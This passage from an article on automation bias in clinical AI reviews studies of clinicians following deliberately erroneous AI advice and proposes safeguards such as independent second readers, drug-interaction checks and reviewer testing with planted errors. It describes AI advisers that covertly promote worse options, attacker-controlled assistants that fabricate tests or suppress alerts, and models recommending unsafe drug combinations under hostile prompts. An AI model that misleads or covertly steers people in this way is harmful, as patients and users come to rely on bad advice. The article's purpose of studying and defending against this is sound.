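*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues that did measure unaided performance. In that study, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

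An assistant that is wrong only some of the time can still cause harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. The group that received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group that received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower on average.

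In one of these cases, Bihorac writes, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A program that compares every cited test with the record could catch a made-up test like this without assessing the diagnosis.

Experience helped radiologists somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures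 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

People outside medicine also struggle to notice bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people who consulted an AI adviser on financial or emotional decisions. Advisers that covertly promoted a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold. More than three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful.

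Clinicians' accounts are more reassuring than the experiments. In a survey by Mahdavi (2026), cardiologists described AI recommendations as advisory and said they would order more tests or ask for a second opinion if they disagreed. But clinicians have no reason to take these steps unless they notice a problem, and the physicians in the October experiment mostly reported nothing unusual.

The law may also discourage clinicians from overruling a model. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that researchers found these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A hospital that relies on clinicians to overrule bad advice should make sure its policies support them when they do.

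### Review that does not depend on the model's advice

Clinicians can write down their own assessment before they see the model's, but this may not be enough if they can change it afterwards. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI system became steadily less reliable. Writing down their own assessment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

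*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before or after they gave their own answer, in a trial with 70 US physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written cases and those who answered first scored 82%, not a significant difference. Physicians using ordinary references scored 75%. Nobody had tampered with the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order would limit the damage from an attack.

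Another problem in the trial arose when physicians answered first. They pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The model's list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when the model went first. Agreement between the two was therefore weak evidence that either was right. For the model's opinion to be independent, the software has to withhold the physician's answer until the model has finished.

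A second clinician who has not seen the output offers better protection, provided that any disagreement goes to a third person. Suppose a hostile assistant leads the first clinician to a harmful choice in 49 of 100 decisions, and a second clinician working without it would make the same choice 5% of the time. Two or three harmful choices would then go unchallenged. If both clinicians used the assistant, about 24 would go unchallenged if its effects on them were independent. The number would probably be higher, because both would read similar arguments.

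Few hospitals could afford a second reading for every decision, so it makes most sense for decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse. A second reading also depends on reliable evidence, so it may not catch an edited scan.

A fixed drug-interaction check is much cheaper. It compares a new order with the patient's other drugs, regardless of how persuasive the model's explanation is. A suitable rule would block ibuprofen with warfarin, a combination that several models recommended when given hostile prompts. A similar rule could block thalidomide for a pregnant patient.

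These checks catch only errors that someone has written a rule for. They would not flag a missed diagnosis, an unnecessary scan or a needed drug that nobody ordered. They also depend on an accurate drug list. If a chatbot's summary leaves out warfarin and the check uses that summary, the ibuprofen order will pass. The check should take its list directly from the pharmacy or prescribing system.

A model can also act as the reviewer, commenting only after a clinician has documented a decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of this arrangement. Experts examined 1,000 outputs behind the model's most serious alerts and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases and did not follow it at all in 23.2%. Clinicians evidently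 don't always defer to AI, but in this trial they often didn't follow good advice. An attacker who controlled such a system could suppress its alerts, so clinicians should not treat the absence of an alert as approval.

### Testing the reviewers

If a product's safety case depends on human review, the hospital should test the reviewers along with the software. Clinicians can use a test copy of the product to work through past cases, some without AI, some with correct output and some with planted errors. Errors should be uncommon, appearing in perhaps one output in ten, because people who see many errors will become unusually suspicious. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests but not which cases contain errors.

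For example, 25 clinicians could each review 40 outputs, four of them with planted errors. The 100 errors would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the share caught, or somewhat more because each clinician's decisions are correlated. The tester should record the final decision as well as whether the clinician reported a problem, because a clinician may feel uneasy about an answer and still follow it.

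The hospital can then repeat the test with the drug check switched on, and again with a second reader who has not seen the output. Bihorac suggests asking vendors for a similar demonstration, in which the physician and the AI each record an impression independently and the vendor shows what happens when they disagree. The most useful result is the number of planted errors that would have reached a patient despite every check.
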